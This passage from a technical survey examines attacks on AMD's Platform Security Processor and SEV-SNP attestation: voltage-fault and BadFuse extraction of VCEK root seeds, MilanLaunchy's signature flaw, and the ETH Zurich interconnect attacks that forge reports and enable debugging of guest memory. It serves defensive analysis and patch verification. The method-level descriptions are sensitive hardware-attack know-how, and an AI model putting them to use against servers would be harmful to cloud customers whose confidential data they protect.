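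The proposal makes the boot ROM slightly more complicated, which is a drawback because nobody can repair boot ROM code. The researchers considered this manageable, because the boot ROM already reads the PSP OS's header and can use existing hardware for most of the cryptography. The scheme also requires that only the boot ROM can read the secret in the fuses. It could not be applied to Naples, whose boot ROM and fuses were already fixed.

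AMD adopted the same principle in SEV-SNP's VCEK, although researchers have since extracted the secret behind that key too. Shen and Qin note that processors with SEV-SNP also keep a fixed CEK so they can run older SEV virtual machines. A customer who uses the original SEV on a newer server still relies on a key that no update can change.

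## Keys tied to firmware version, and how their root was extracted

AMD's remedy for stolen CEKs was the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which signs SEV-SNP's attestation reports. A chip's VCEKs all come from one secret in its fuses, the root seed. Researchers have defeated this scheme twice on Milan, the first processors to use it. The 2021 attack disturbed the chip's voltage, and the 2026 attack used only software.

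### How a version number becomes part of a key

In its white paper *Strengthening VM Isolation with Integrity Protection and More* (2020), AMD says it designed the VCEK so that older firmware cannot pass as newer firmware. The paper also lists PSP firmware rollback among the threats that SEV-SNP mitigates.

On Milan, the key depends on the SVNs of three pieces of firmware: the PSP's second-stage bootloader, the SEV firmware, and the microcode, which is updatable code inside the x86 cores. Each SVN is a number from 0 to 255. Buhren and Krachenfels decrypted Milan's firmware and read its code to work out how the PSP combines the SVNs.

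The boot ROM begins with the root seed, written here as *S*<sub>255</sub>, and applies a hash function H (SHA-384) to it again and again. For a bootloader with SVN *v*, the result is

*S*<sub>*v*</sub> = H<sup>255 − *v*</sup>(*S*<sub>255</sub>),

where the exponent is the number of times the boot ROM applies H. As on Intel's Alder Lake, a higher SVN means fewer hashes.

Suppose a bootloader with SVN 3 has a flaw, and AMD's current release has SVN 7. The seed for SVN 3 has gone through 252 hashes and the seed for SVN 7 through 248. Anyone who holds the newer seed can compute the older one with four more hashes:

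*S*<sub>3</sub> = H(H(H(H(*S*<sub>7</sub>)))).

An attacker who reinstalls the old bootloader and takes control of it can get *S*<sub>3</sub>, but cannot feasibly reverse the four hashes needed to reach *S*<sub>7</sub>. The attacker can therefore sign reports for SVN 3 and below, but a customer who insists on SVN 7 will reject them, even if AMD never learns of the theft.

The SEV firmware and the microcode have their own chains. The boot ROM puts eight zero bytes in front of *S*<sub>*v*</sub> and hashes the result to get the starting point of the next chain. Without the zeros, the final key would depend only on the total number of hashes, so a bootloader with SVN 3 running SEV firmware with SVN 7 would have the same key as a bootloader with SVN 7 running SEV firmware with SVN 3. The SEV firmware turns the last chain's final value into a private signing key.

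The firmware also receives what it needs to compute the keys of older versions. Cloud companies want this because they may try out an update before they are ready to show it to customers. In its slides on SEV-SNP attestation, AMD distinguishes the version that is running, the version the company has committed to, and the version in the reports, and requires that

reported ≤ committed ≤ current.

A customer therefore has to check every SVN in a report. Buhren and Krachenfels point out that someone who controls an old bootloader can produce a valid key for that bootloader combined with SEV firmware of SVN 255. They don't count this as a flaw, because the old bootloader has more privileges than the SEV firmware and could have misused the key anyway. But a customer can't rely on a high SVN for the SEV firmware if the bootloader's SVN is out of date.

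The scheme depends on the root seed never leaking. Hashing protects newer keys from someone who has an older seed, but someone who has *S*<sub>255</sub> can compute the seed for any version, including versions AMD has not released yet. AMD can't give the chip a new root seed. Only the boot ROM is supposed to see the root seed, as Buhren and colleagues proposed in 2019. The boot ROM also has to rely on the SVN in the bootloader's header, and only AMD's signature guarantees that number.

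### The 2021 voltage attack

Buhren and Krachenfels attacked the boot ROM's check of AMD's public key. They put their own public key in the flash chip and briefly lowered the PSP's voltage while the boot ROM was checking the key's hash, hoping the voltage drop would make the PSP accept it. They picked this check because everything the PSP loads afterwards depends on it, and because it comes so early that a failed attempt takes only seconds.

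The voltage comes from a regulator on the motherboard, which receives commands from the processor over a small set of wires. The researchers connected a microcontroller to these wires to send their own commands. The microcontroller also monitored traffic to the flash chip. If the PSP kept reading from the chip, it had accepted the false key. If it stopped, it had rejected the key or crashed, and the microcontroller reset the machine and tried again.

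The microcontroller cost about $30 and the flash programmer about $12. The researchers tested one processor from each of the three EPYC generations then on sale: Naples, Rome and Milan, which use AMD's Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 core designs. The attack worked on all three. Fewer than one attempt in 500 succeeded even with the best settings, but the equipment could make about 1,100 attempts an hour without supervision. The average time to a successful attempt ranged from 13.5 minutes on Naples to 46.5 minutes on Milan. Preparing the Milan machine took less than four hours.

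The researchers extracted the boot ROM and the secret used to derive the CEK from all three processors. On Rome, they also loaded altered SEV firmware that ignored the customer's ban on debugging, an attack that had previously worked only on Naples. On Milan, they extracted the seeds used to derive the VCEK. As in 2019, they proved they had the keys by signing the title of their paper with them.

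The researchers could compute the VCEK for every firmware version because they controlled the SVN. Once the boot ROM had accepted their public key, it also accepted any firmware header they signed, so they gave their own bootloader an SVN of 255, for which the formula requires no hashes. The boot ROM then passed *S*<sub>254</sub> and the start of the next chain for SVN 255 to their code. Together, these are enough to compute the chip's VCEK for every combination of versions, though the researchers never read the root seed itself.

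With these keys, an attacker can fake a protected machine much as with a stolen CEK. The attack on virtual machines that are already running differs slightly, because SEV-SNP leaves migration between servers to a migration agent, which is a small virtual machine. The customer checks the agent's attestation report to decide whether to trust it. An attacker can forge a report for a malicious agent, which then receives the key that decrypts the customer's memory. Some cloud companies sign reports with a different key that they load into the chip, but Shen and Qin note that the VCEK protects this key in transit, so it is no safer than the VCEK.

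Buhren and Krachenfels concluded that customers must consider SEV's remote attestation broken on all three generations. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave the researchers no official statement.

### Preventing the fault or limiting the damage

The researchers considered ways to prevent this error in the PSP. Smartcards often contain circuits that detect sudden voltage changes, and Nvidia has filed a patent for a version in which parts of a chip with separate power supplies monitor one another. The boot ROM could also repeat important checks, so that an attacker would have to cause several well-timed errors. Encrypting the commands to the voltage regulator would not help much, because an attacker could replace the regulator. Moving the regulator inside the chip would still leave the PSP exposed to electromagnetic pulses, which can cause similar errors.

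Their other proposal is meant for cases where attackers do manage to run their own code, and would make the keys they extract useless. AMD ties the VCEK to a version number, and only AMD's signature ties that number to the code. The researchers suggested deriving the key from a hash of the code, as in the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a design from the industry group that publishes the TPM standard. An attacker who replaced the bootloader would then get a key derived from the replacement, and AMD would not have issued a certificate for that key.

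DICE would make updates harder to manage. Every new release would change the key, even if it fixed no security flaw. Firmware also could no longer compute the keys of earlier versions for a cloud company that isn't ready to stop using them. Buhren and Krachenfels said they could not fully judge whether this would be practical for AMD.

### faulTPM

AMD's Ryzen chips are also vulnerable to voltage faults. In 2023, Jacob and colleagues used such faults to extract the secret from which the PSP derives the storage keys of its firmware TPM. With those keys and a copy of the flash chip's contents, they could read everything the TPM held, including keys that it should release only after a normal boot or a correct PIN. Once attackers have extracted the secret, they can read anything the TPM stores later by copying the flash chip's contents again.

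This defeats BitLocker in its default mode. If the owner has also set a PIN, the attacker still has to guess it, but can do so on another computer, without the TPM's limit, which on Windows is normally one guess every ten minutes after 32 failures. Only a long, complex PIN therefore still protects a BitLocker disk. The Linux tool systemd-cryptenroll was weaker because its PIN only controlled access to the TPM, so a disk had no protection once the TPM was compromised. Jacob and colleagues concluded that, against this attack, a reasonable passphrase without a TPM is safer than a TPM with a PIN.

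Ferreira (2026), in *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs*, reported that newer flaws weaken PINs further, cutting the maximum time needed to guess a six-digit PIN from 19 years to 20 days.

### MilanLaunchy and the signature on encrypted code

Shen and Qin wanted to extract Milan's root seed without touching the hardware. They needed a way to run code on the PSP, so they searched AMD's old security bulletins and chose CVE-2021-26315, a flaw AMD had disclosed in November 2021 with little technical detail. CIRCL's *CVE-2021-26315* (2021), an entry in a public vulnerability database, classes it as insufficient verification of data authenticity and links it to encrypted firmware images.

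Early Milan firmware was encrypted as well as signed. The boot ROM contains a key that unlocks a second key, stored in the flash chip. The second key unlocks a third, which decrypts the firmware. An attacker who changes the second key therefore changes what comes out of the decryption. Whether the PSP notices depends on what AMD's signature covers:

| Core design | What the PSP checks | What happens if an attacker changes the decryption key |
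|---|---|---|
| Zen 1 | A signature on the header and the decrypted code | The code changes and the signature fails |
| Zen 3 (Milan) | A signature on the header and the encrypted code | The code changes but the signature remains valid |
| Zen 4 and Zen 5 | A signature on the header and the encrypted code, plus a hash of the decrypted code | The code changes and the hash doesn't match |

On Milan, AMD signed the text stored in flash rather than the code the PSP would run, so a correct signature and a sound check did not guarantee that the code was authentic.

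AMD had added some protection for the second key, a keyed checksum called an HMAC. But the same secret both creates and checks an HMAC, and that secret is identical in every Milan boot ROM. Someone who extracts it from one chip can create valid checksums for all Milan chips.

Decrypting firmware with the wrong key normally produces random bytes. Shen and Qin tried different keys until the first four bytes formed an instruction of their choice. This takes about 2<sup>32</sup> attempts, or a few minutes on average. Choosing two instructions would take about 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, which is too many to try, but one is enough if it makes the PSP jump to code the attacker has already placed in its memory.

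Another oversight in the boot ROM made that possible. The boot ROM copies firmware into the PSP's memory before checking it, and doesn't erase the copy if the check fails. An attacker can therefore load a program into memory and leave it there, even if it is certain to fail the check.

Shen and Qin named the attack MilanLaunchy. It gives the attacker full control of the PSP, and the server's operating system then starts as usual. The attacker can read the results from main memory, whereas earlier researchers had to collect their results with equipment attached to the flash chip.

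### Why the VCEK contained the flaw

AMD can't fix Milan's boot ROM, which accepts any bootloader with a valid AMD signature, however old. An attacker can therefore reinstall the encrypted firmware and use MilanLaunchy on any Milan server, even a fully updated one.

AMD's 2021 update nevertheless protected SEV-SNP customers. AMD stopped encrypting the firmware and raised the bootloader's SVN. MilanLaunchy works only with the older, encrypted releases, and their headers still have AMD's signature, so the attacker can't change the SVN to 255 as Buhren and Krachenfels did. The boot ROM reads the old SVN and provides the seed for that version, from which the attacker can't compute the key of any later release.

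This is the best evidence that tying keys to versions can work. The flaw is permanent, and anyone who controls the host can exploit it, but AMD restored trust in attestation by raising one number.

AMD's bulletin of 12 May 2026, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that is not possible on firmware released since. That is accurate about the firmware, but it could mislead server owners, because an attacker can reinstall the old version. The VCEK protects only people who request an attestation report and check the SVNs. Shen and Qin warn that someone could tamper with a server before delivery, and that a buyer who doesn't use SEV-SNP would have no such report to check. As a precaution, they recommend reinstalling an official firmware image, while AMD recommends preventing unauthorised changes to the flash chip.

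AMD's Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation processors have the same boot ROM but no VCEK. AMD lists no fixed firmware version for them and only recommends protecting the flash chip.

### BadFuse and the writable secret

Shen and Qin then used their control of the PSP to examine the fuses. The read protection worked as AMD intended. Once the boot ROM had loaded the root seed, the hardware blocked access to those fuses until the machine was next powered off, and reads returned only zeros.

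Burning fuses is a separate function with its own hardware. The bootloader needs this function so that computer manufacturers can burn in the hash of their own key and lock a processor to their BIOS. Shen and Qin found that, in the factory configuration, the bootloader can also burn the fuses that hold AMD's secrets. AMD either omitted write protection for these fuses or left it off by default. The researchers call the resulting attack BadFuse and describe two ways to carry it out.

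One of them uses an undocumented feature. The boot ROM normally compares AMD's public key with a hash in the ROM, but if a certain group of fuses contains a different hash, it uses that hash instead. The attacker burns in the hash of their own public key, signs a bootloader with an SVN of 255, and receives the seeds at the top of the chain, which is the same result as the 2021 attack but without soldering.

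The other method recovers the root seed one bit at a time. It relies on the fact that burning can turn a 0 into a 1 but never a 1 into a 0, and that burning a fuse that is already 1 does no harm. The attacker can't see the seed, but can see whether the VCEK changes. Imagine a seed of only four bits, 0101:

| Bit the attacker burns | Seed before (hidden) | Seed after (hidden) | Does the VCEK change? | What the attacker learns |
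|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0101 | 1101 | Yes | The bit was 0 |
| Second | 1101 | 1101 | No | The bit was 1 |
| Third | 1101 | 1111 | Yes | The bit was 0 |
| Fourth | 1111 | 1111 | No | The bit was 1 |

The last column gives the original seed, 0101, which the attacker recovered without reading any fuses. The hashing that protects the VCEK doesn't prevent this, because changing any bit of the seed changes the whole key, and the attacker only needs to know whether the key changed.

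The real seed has 256 bits, so the attacker burns 256 fuses and fully restarts the machine after each one, because the boot ROM reads the fuses only at startup. Guessing the seed instead would take up to 2<sup>256</sup> attempts. Afterward, every bit of the seed in the chip is 1, so the chip's VCEK no longer matches AMD's certificates. That chip is useless for genuine attestation, but the attacker knows the original seed and can use it to sign reports on any computer.

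AMD designed a safeguard that would have obstructed this method, but Shen and Qin found that it was switched off. The fuses have room for error-correction data and a checksum for the root seed, and the boot ROM can refuse to start if these don't match the seed. Altering many bits of the seed would have triggered this check.

### AMD's reply and the processors affected

Shen and Qin sent AMD the details of BadFuse on 8 April 2026. AMD replied three weeks later that it didn't believe any action was necessary. It reasoned that an attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

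BadFuse does rely on MilanLaunchy, as the researchers confirmed to AMD, but that doesn't support AMD's conclusion. AMD could call MilanLaunchy mitigated because the VCEK limited the attacker to the keys of old firmware. BadFuse removes that mitigation by giving the attacker the root seed. It could also use any other flaw that gives control of Milan's bootloader.

AMD may still have been right that a firmware update would achieve little, because the attacker chooses which firmware to run and would choose a release from before the update. A patch would have been less useful to customers than a warning that Milan reports can't prove anything about a host that might be hostile.

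The two papers support different conclusions for different generations:

| Generation | Voltage fault (2021) | MilanLaunchy (2026) | BadFuse (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naples (Zen 1) | Demonstrated; exposes the CEK | Signature scheme not vulnerable | Not tested |
| Rome (Zen 2) | Demonstrated; exposes the CEK | Not tested | Not tested |
| Milan (Zen 3) | Demonstrated; exposes the CEK and every VCEK | Demonstrated | Demonstrated; exposes every VCEK |
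| Genoa (Zen 4) and Turin (Zen 5) | Not tested | Signature scheme not vulnerable | Not tested |

The last row matters most to customers choosing a server today. Genoa and Turin check the decrypted code, so MilanLaunchy fails on them, but nobody has published a test of whether their secret fuses are writable. An attacker would need another way to run code on the PSP before trying to write to the fuses.

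Shen and Qin propose several changes for future chips:

- The hardware should prevent anyone from burning the root seed's fuses after the chip leaves the factory.
- The boot ROM should always enforce the error-correction data and the checksum.
- Processors with a VCEK should not accept an alternative public key from the fuses. If they must, the key's hash should be an ingredient of the VCEK, so that firmware signed with a different key gets different seeds.
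- AMD could adopt DICE, with the drawbacks that Buhren and Krachenfels described.

Write protection is probably the most important of these. DICE would stop an attacker from using a false bootloader to obtain the keys of a genuine one, but it wouldn't prevent the bit-by-bit method, which works with any key derived from the seed as long as the attacker can see when the key changes.

### Whether physical attacks are out of scope

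AMD's white paper rules out protection against only some physical attacks, although AMD and others often answer attacks like the one from 2021 by saying that SEV-SNP isn't meant to withstand physical access. According to the paper, SEV technologies can protect against someone who removes the memory chips and analyses them elsewhere, but not against someone who manipulates the memory bus while a virtual machine is running. AMD's reason was that bus attacks are very complex and require significant local access and resources. The paper treats the PSP as fully trusted and doesn't mention voltage faults in it.

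Asad and colleagues exclude a broader range of attacks, including voltage faults. They think recent attacks confirm that AMD was right to exclude all physical attacks, because defending against them requires a different and much more expensive approach. The company that houses the servers can provide that defence with guards, locks and procedures.

AMD's argument about complexity has become less convincing over time. The equipment for the 2021 attack cost about $42. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented a small, cheap circuit board that sits between a server and its memory and can be installed within minutes. The board makes the memory discard selected writes, so a protected virtual machine keeps running on old data. The attack works against both AMD's and Intel's technologies, and on Intel's it also let the researchers forge attestation reports.

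The argument about guards and locks is better, but it applies only when attackers need to reach the server that runs the customer's virtual machine, as they do when they manipulate AMD's memory bus to interfere with that machine. Attackers who want a VCEK can use any Milan processor, just as they could use any Naples chip to get a CEK. For key extraction, "physical access" therefore describes how the attacker got the key and is a poor guide to how well a customer's server is protected.

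AMD has not applied the exclusion consistently either. It responded to BadRAM, an attack in which a memory module misreports its size so that two addresses lead to the same data. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* describes a startup check for such duplicate addresses, and bit 5 of the platform information in an attestation report shows whether the machine passed. But in September 2025, AMD announced in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it would not mitigate a physical attack of the same general type, because the attack was outside the scope set by the white paper.

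AMD also considered the physical attack in its August 2026 bulletin out of scope, but mitigated it anyway. Muyan Shen, one of the two researchers behind BadFuse, reported the attack, which could let someone run code on the PSP. AMD described the fixes as an additional layer of defence. It released the first for Turin in November 2025, followed by fixes for Milan and Genoa in December and for the embedded versions between January and April 2026.

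AMD didn't explain why it treated the two cases differently. Cost is a likely reason, because AMD could address the 2026 attack by changing firmware, while a full defence against devices on the memory bus would probably need new hardware. Severity may also have mattered, since an attacker who runs code on the PSP threatens the keys behind attestation as well as one customer's memory. AMD evidently doesn't consider "out of scope" a sufficient reason to leave a flaw unfixed.

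The 2026 bulletin also matters for BadFuse, because it shows there was at least one way to run code on the Genoa and Turin PSPs before the fixes. It is unclear whether that code would have had enough privileges to burn fuses, or whether the fuses would have allowed it.

AMD didn't change the bootloader's SVN when it fixed Milan, so customers can't use it to check whether a server has the fix. The bulletin refers them instead to bit 5 of the platform information, which reports the memory check. But the PSP's firmware writes that bit. Unless AMD raised one of the other SVNs, Milan servers with and without the fix have the same VCEK, so an attacker who runs code on an unfixed server could set the bit and sign the report with a valid key.

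## Correct firmware misled by the rest of the chip

In 2025 and 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich broke SEV-SNP four times without running their own code on the PSP or extracting any of its keys. The PSP ran AMD's firmware as written, but the hypervisor could change other parts of the chip that control where the PSP's reads and writes go and whether they take effect.

Of the four attacks, only BreakFAST is strictly a confused deputy attack, because the hypervisor uses the PSP's privileges. The other three interfere with the PSP's own work.

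### The interconnect and the ownership table

AMD builds its server processors from several pieces of silicon connected by Infinity Fabric. The ETH Zurich group's *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* describes the interconnect's two parts. The Data Fabric carries reads and writes between the x86 cores, the PSP, main memory and devices. The Control Fabric gives access to the configuration registers of every component on the chip, including the registers that set the Data Fabric's routes.

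Each read or write goes to an address. Most addresses lead to main memory, but some lead to devices, which software controls by writing to them. The BIOS and the hypervisor have traditionally configured this mapping, which was safe as long as cloud customers trusted both. SEV-SNP treats both as possible attackers, but AMD still let them change parts of the mapping.

SEV-SNP also relies on the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory. The original SEV encrypted memory but didn't stop the hypervisor from rearranging it. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) gives the example of a program with one function that checks a login and another that always returns zero, which means a successful login. A hypervisor that swaps the pages holding the two functions can log in without decrypting either page.

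Under SEV-SNP, the ownership table has an entry for each 4-kilobyte page, recording which virtual machine owns it and the address at which that machine expects to find it. The x86 cores check the table and block the hypervisor from writing to a customer's pages. The IOMMU, which controls devices' access to memory, applies the same check to them. A server with four terabytes of memory needs a 16-gigabyte table, which is too large to keep on the chip, so AMD stores it in main memory, where the table's own entries protect it.

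The table also protects the guest context page, where the PSP keeps its record of a virtual machine. This page contains the hash that goes into attestation reports and the customer's policy, including whether to allow debugging. The PSP encrypts the page with a key that it changes at every boot, but it doesn't check whether anyone has altered the encrypted data. An attacker who gets past the ownership table can exploit this in two ways:

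- They can copy the encrypted hash of a genuine virtual machine and paste it over the hash of a malicious one. If both context pages occupied the same physical address, the hash decrypts correctly, and the PSP signs a report that describes the genuine machine.
- They can alter the encrypted block that contains the policy. The block then decrypts to random bits, with a 50% chance that debugging is now allowed. The attacker repeats this until it is, and the PSP's debugging commands then decrypt the customer's memory.

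The four attacks defeat the table in different ways:

| Attack | What the hypervisor could change | False assumption in the PSP's firmware | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse (October 2025) | The ownership table, through data left in the processor's caches | Nothing else can alter the table during setup | Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | The routes to main memory | The PSP's writes reach the table | Zen 5 |
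| BreakFAST (May 2026) | The addresses of components on the chip | An address that passes the checks leads to main memory | Zen 4 and Zen 5 |
| Staleus (June 2026) | A setting that keeps the PSP's view of memory consistent with the caches | The PSP reads current data, and nothing overwrites what it writes | Zen 4 and Zen 5 |

### RMPocalypse and the unfinished table

The ownership table can't protect itself until it is complete, so it needs other protection while the PSP sets it up. AMD's published source code describes two temporary barriers, one in the x86 cores and one at the memory controller. Schlüter and Shinde ran a program on an x86 core that kept writing to the table during setup. By ruling out other explanations, they concluded that the barrier in the cores was missing or inactive.

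The barrier at the memory controller stopped writes from reaching main memory, but the attacker's data stayed in the core's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recent changes before they are written to main memory. When setup was complete, the PSP removed the barrier and the cores began to enforce the table. According to the project's website, *RMPocalypse* (2025), the cores check the table before data enters the cache, not when it leaves. The attacker's data could therefore move from the cache to main memory and overwrite part of the finished table.

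An attacker needs to change only eight bytes. The table takes up many pages, and one entry protects the page that contains it. Changing that entry makes its page writable, and the attacker can then unlock the neighbouring pages until the whole table is writable.

Schlüter and Shinde used this to forge attestation reports and enable debugging. Ten attempts to enable debugging had a 99.9% chance of success and took at most 7.2 milliseconds in total. They also restored a virtual machine's processor registers to an earlier state and injected code into its kernel.

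### Fabricked and the missing writes

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack in which a malicious BIOS changes the routes of the Data Fabric, the chip's interconnect. This misdirects the PSP's writes to the ownership table, and the chip discards them. The PSP still completes its setup as if it had filled in the table, and the attacker can then read and change customers' memory and forge reports. Tom's Hardware reports a 100% success rate in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

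AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the flaw to PSP firmware that didn't verify that the routing settings were locked. The firmware has to check because a malicious BIOS can leave them unlocked. AMD's description mentions only Zen 5 products, but the bulletin also lists fixes for Milan and Genoa. AMD scored the flaw 5.9 out of 10, counting harm to data integrity but not confidentiality, even though the researchers could read customers' memory.

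### BreakFAST and the borrowed privileges

The hypervisor can change the addresses of some components inside the processor, such as the one that manages power. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, found six such components listed in AMD's open-source startup code. When they moved these components to addresses that the x86 cores could reach, they could read the registers, but many of their writes had no effect.

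They suspected that the cores lacked the necessary privileges. AMD's source code describes trust levels for requests on the Data Fabric, from 0, the most trusted, to 7. The PSP has level 0, and ordinary software on the x86 cores has level 7. The researchers therefore needed the PSP to write to the components for them, and they used its debugging commands to make it do so:

1. The hypervisor starts a virtual machine of its own and allows debugging on it.
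2. It moves a component's addresses so that they overlap a page of this virtual machine's memory.
3. It asks the PSP to copy data into that page. The PSP confirms that the virtual machine owns the page and allows debugging, both of which are true.
4. The PSP writes to the page's address. The hub that connects the PSP to the Data Fabric gives the component priority over main memory, so the data goes to the component with the PSP's privileges.

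The most useful component was FASTREG, which gave the attack its name. It provides a window onto one megabyte of the Control Fabric's four-gigabyte address space. The hypervisor lacks the privileges to move the window, but it could now make the PSP move it and then write through it. This gave the hypervisor control of any register on the Control Fabric. The researchers changed only registers that AMD had documented, because others might control voltage regulators and changing them could damage the machine.

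They then switched off the IOMMU's ownership checks, which took 133 milliseconds and had to be done only once per boot. After that, an ordinary graphics card under the hypervisor's control could overwrite a customer's guest context page. In 100,000 trials, they switched on debugging every time, in 3.2 milliseconds on average and 25 at most. Replacing the hash to forge a report also always worked, and took 1.1 milliseconds on average.

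The hypervisor pauses the customer's virtual machine during the debugging attack and restores the context page before resuming it. The customer may notice a short delay, but ordinary pauses also cause delays.

Giersfeld and colleagues identify three root causes and say that fixing at least one of them could prevent the attack:

| Root cause | Proposed fix | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The PSP uses its highest privileges even for copying ordinary memory at the hypervisor's request | Use lower privileges for these requests | May need new hardware |
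| The hypervisor can move a component's addresses on top of main memory, and the PSP doesn't detect the change | Lock the addresses before untrusted code runs, and have the PSP reject any that overlap main memory | Must cover undocumented components too |
| The hub sends the PSP's request to the component even though the PSP has marked it as meant for main memory | Make the hub follow the mark | May be impossible on current hardware |

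The researchers couldn't test these fixes because doing so would require changes to AMD's firmware or hardware. In bulletin AMD-SB-3030, AMD describes the problem as missing lock protection, which matches the second cause.

AMD also says in its bulletin that an attacker who controls the Control Fabric could run code on the PSP of a Genoa or Turin server, and it scores this flaw 8.5. The researchers never ran code on the PSP, and AMD doesn't explain how an attacker would. If AMD is right, the attacker could probably use the PSP's signing key directly. They might also be able to try BadFuse on these newer processors without the physical access that the attack in AMD's August 2026 bulletin required.

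### Staleus and the outdated memory

Several caches can hold different versions of the same data, so the processor has to make sure that each component gets the latest one. This is called cache coherence. Schlüter and Shinde first suspected that RMPocalypse worked because the PSP's memory accesses were not coherent with the x86 caches, but their tests pointed to a missing barrier instead. In Staleus, they found that a malicious hypervisor could switch this coherence off.

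*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a bridge between the PSP and the Data Fabric with a coherence setting that the hypervisor can change. With coherence off, the PSP reads old data from main memory while the x86 cores hold newer data in their caches. When the PSP writes to main memory, a cache can later overwrite the result with its own version. Schlüter and Shinde used this to forge the guest context page, switch on debugging, and read and change the memory of a virtual machine that had passed attestation.

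AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says that the attack depends on a race condition and scores the flaw 4.0. The researchers report a 100% success rate. Both can be true, because a hypervisor decides when virtual machines run and when to send commands to the PSP, which makes precise timing easier. SecurityWeek reports that the official description of RMPocalypse also calls it a race condition, although the researchers found that their write always succeeded.

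The ETH Zurich group argues that nobody can exhaustively test an interconnect with dozens of interdependent components, so more attacks of this kind are likely. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* (2026) reported another attack from ETH Zurich, Mior, in which an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the BIOS can alter a virtual machine's memory and fake its signed report. AMD planned to send computer manufacturers platform firmware to address Mior in December.

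Giersfeld and colleagues couldn't determine whether Intel's ME can be misled in the same way, because Intel publishes too little about how its processors control access to their internal connections.

### False reports with a genuine signature

Customers see a valid signature whether an attacker forged the report with a stolen key or a genuine PSP signed a false report, but the two cases need different remedies.

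Updating the customer's server doesn't help against a stolen endorsement key, because the attacker can sign with it on any computer. The remedies are revoking the key, which requires AMD to learn of the theft, and tying keys to firmware versions, which works only if the root seed is safe.

In the ETH Zurich attacks, the hypervisor changes what a genuine PSP signs. The attacker does not obtain the signing key, so each new false report requires control of a vulnerable server. A firmware update is a better remedy than revoking the chip's key, which would stop these reports but leave the server useless for attestation even after AMD had fixed the flaw.

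The customer still has to know that the server has the update. If AMD raised an SVN with the fix, customers can use the VCEK to confirm this by requiring the new SVN, except on Milan, where attackers can extract the root seeds. A higher SVN would also make obsolete any VCEK that an attacker had copied by running code on the PSP through BreakFAST.

### How a customer can check for a fix

AMD's bulletins sometimes list, under the heading "TCB value", the lowest SVN that a fixed server should report. Some also list a mitigation bit, which the firmware sets in the report to show that a particular fix is in place. Thomas-Krenn's *Security Advisories for AMD-SB-3029* shows that AMD also assigned such a bit to a microcode fix in November 2025.

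An SVN is stronger evidence than a mitigation bit, because an attacker who runs code on the PSP could falsely set either a mitigation bit or bit 5 of the platform information.

The table shows what AMD told customers to look for after each attack, with hexadecimal values converted to decimal. "TEE" refers to the PSP's operating system.

| Bulletin | Milan | Genoa | Turin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked, April 2026 | SEV firmware SVN 29, mitigation bit 4 | SEV firmware SVN 28 | SEV firmware SVN 5 |
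| BreakFAST, May 2026 | SEV firmware SVN 29, mitigation bit 4 | Bootloader SVN 12 | TEE SVN 2 |
| BreakFAST, revised 24 September 2026 | None | None | None |
| Staleus, June 2026 | Not listed as affected | None | None |

On 24 September 2026, AMD replaced the mitigation bits and TCB values in its BreakFAST bulletin with "N/A". The revision note doesn't give a reason. The old values may have been wrong, or may not have reliably distinguished servers with the fix from servers without it. Customers no longer have a value that AMD says will confirm that a server has the fix.

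A server that reports the SVNs listed in the Fabricked bulletin probably also has the fix for BreakFAST, because AMD released both fixes in the same firmware package for each processor generation. On Genoa and Turin, that package also contains the fix for Staleus. On Milan, where the Fabricked bulletin lists SEV firmware SVN 29 for the package, it also contains the fix for the physical attack in AMD's August bulletin.

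This inference could fail if a cloud company updates the SEV firmware without installing the rest of the package. AMD releases the two separately. Its SEV firmware for Mior is dated August 2026, months before the planned release of the platform firmware. For Genoa, the May version of the BreakFAST bulletin also listed the bootloader's SVN rather than the SEV firmware's, which suggests that the SEV firmware's SVN alone may not be enough.

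A cautious customer can require every SVN that AMD has listed for the package, including those it later withdrew. A server that falls short probably lacks at least one of the fixes, but one that meets them all could still be vulnerable to BreakFAST. The customer could ask the cloud company which BIOS version it has installed, but would have to trust the answer.

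## How flaws were found, how long it took, and how fixes reached machines

Most of the flaws described so far were in products for years before anyone published them. The table covers fourteen major cases, and its last column shows the number of months from the launch of the earliest affected product to publication. For the 2021 voltage attack, the count starts at the launch of Milan instead.

| Case and publication date | Part affected | Attacker needed | Patchable? | Keys lost? | Months from launch |
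|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMT login bypass, May 2017 | AMT in the ME's firmware | Network | Yes | No | 88 (AMT 6, January 2010) |
| SA-00086, November 2017 | ME startup module | Administrator or flash programmer | Yes, but rollback undoes the fix | Yes, replaceable | 27 (Skylake, August 2015) |
| CTS Labs flaws, March 2018 | PSP firmware and a desktop chipset | Administrator | Yes for the PSP | None shown | 12 (Ryzen, March 2017) |
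| CVE-2019-0090, May 2019 | ME boot ROM | Physical access | No, only a workaround | No | 45 (Skylake) |
| SEV key exchange flaw, June 2019 | SEV firmware | Hypervisor | Yes | PDH, replaceable | 24 (Naples, June 2017) |
| CEK extraction, August 2019 | PSP firmware | Flash access to any one Naples server | Yes, but rollback undoes the fix | CEK, permanently | 26 (Naples) |
| Voltage attack, August 2021 | PSP boot ROM | Physical access | No | CEK and every VCEK, permanently | 5 (Milan, March 2021) |
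| CVE-2021-0146, November 2021 | Debug logic in low-power Intel chips | Physical access | In part | Yes, including a key shared by a whole generation | 62 (Apollo Lake, September 2016) |
| Three SEV-SNP firmware flaws, August 2024 | SEV firmware | Hypervisor | Yes | No | 41 (Milan) |
| RMPocalypse, October 2025 | Setup of the ownership table | Hypervisor | Yes | No | 55 (Milan) |
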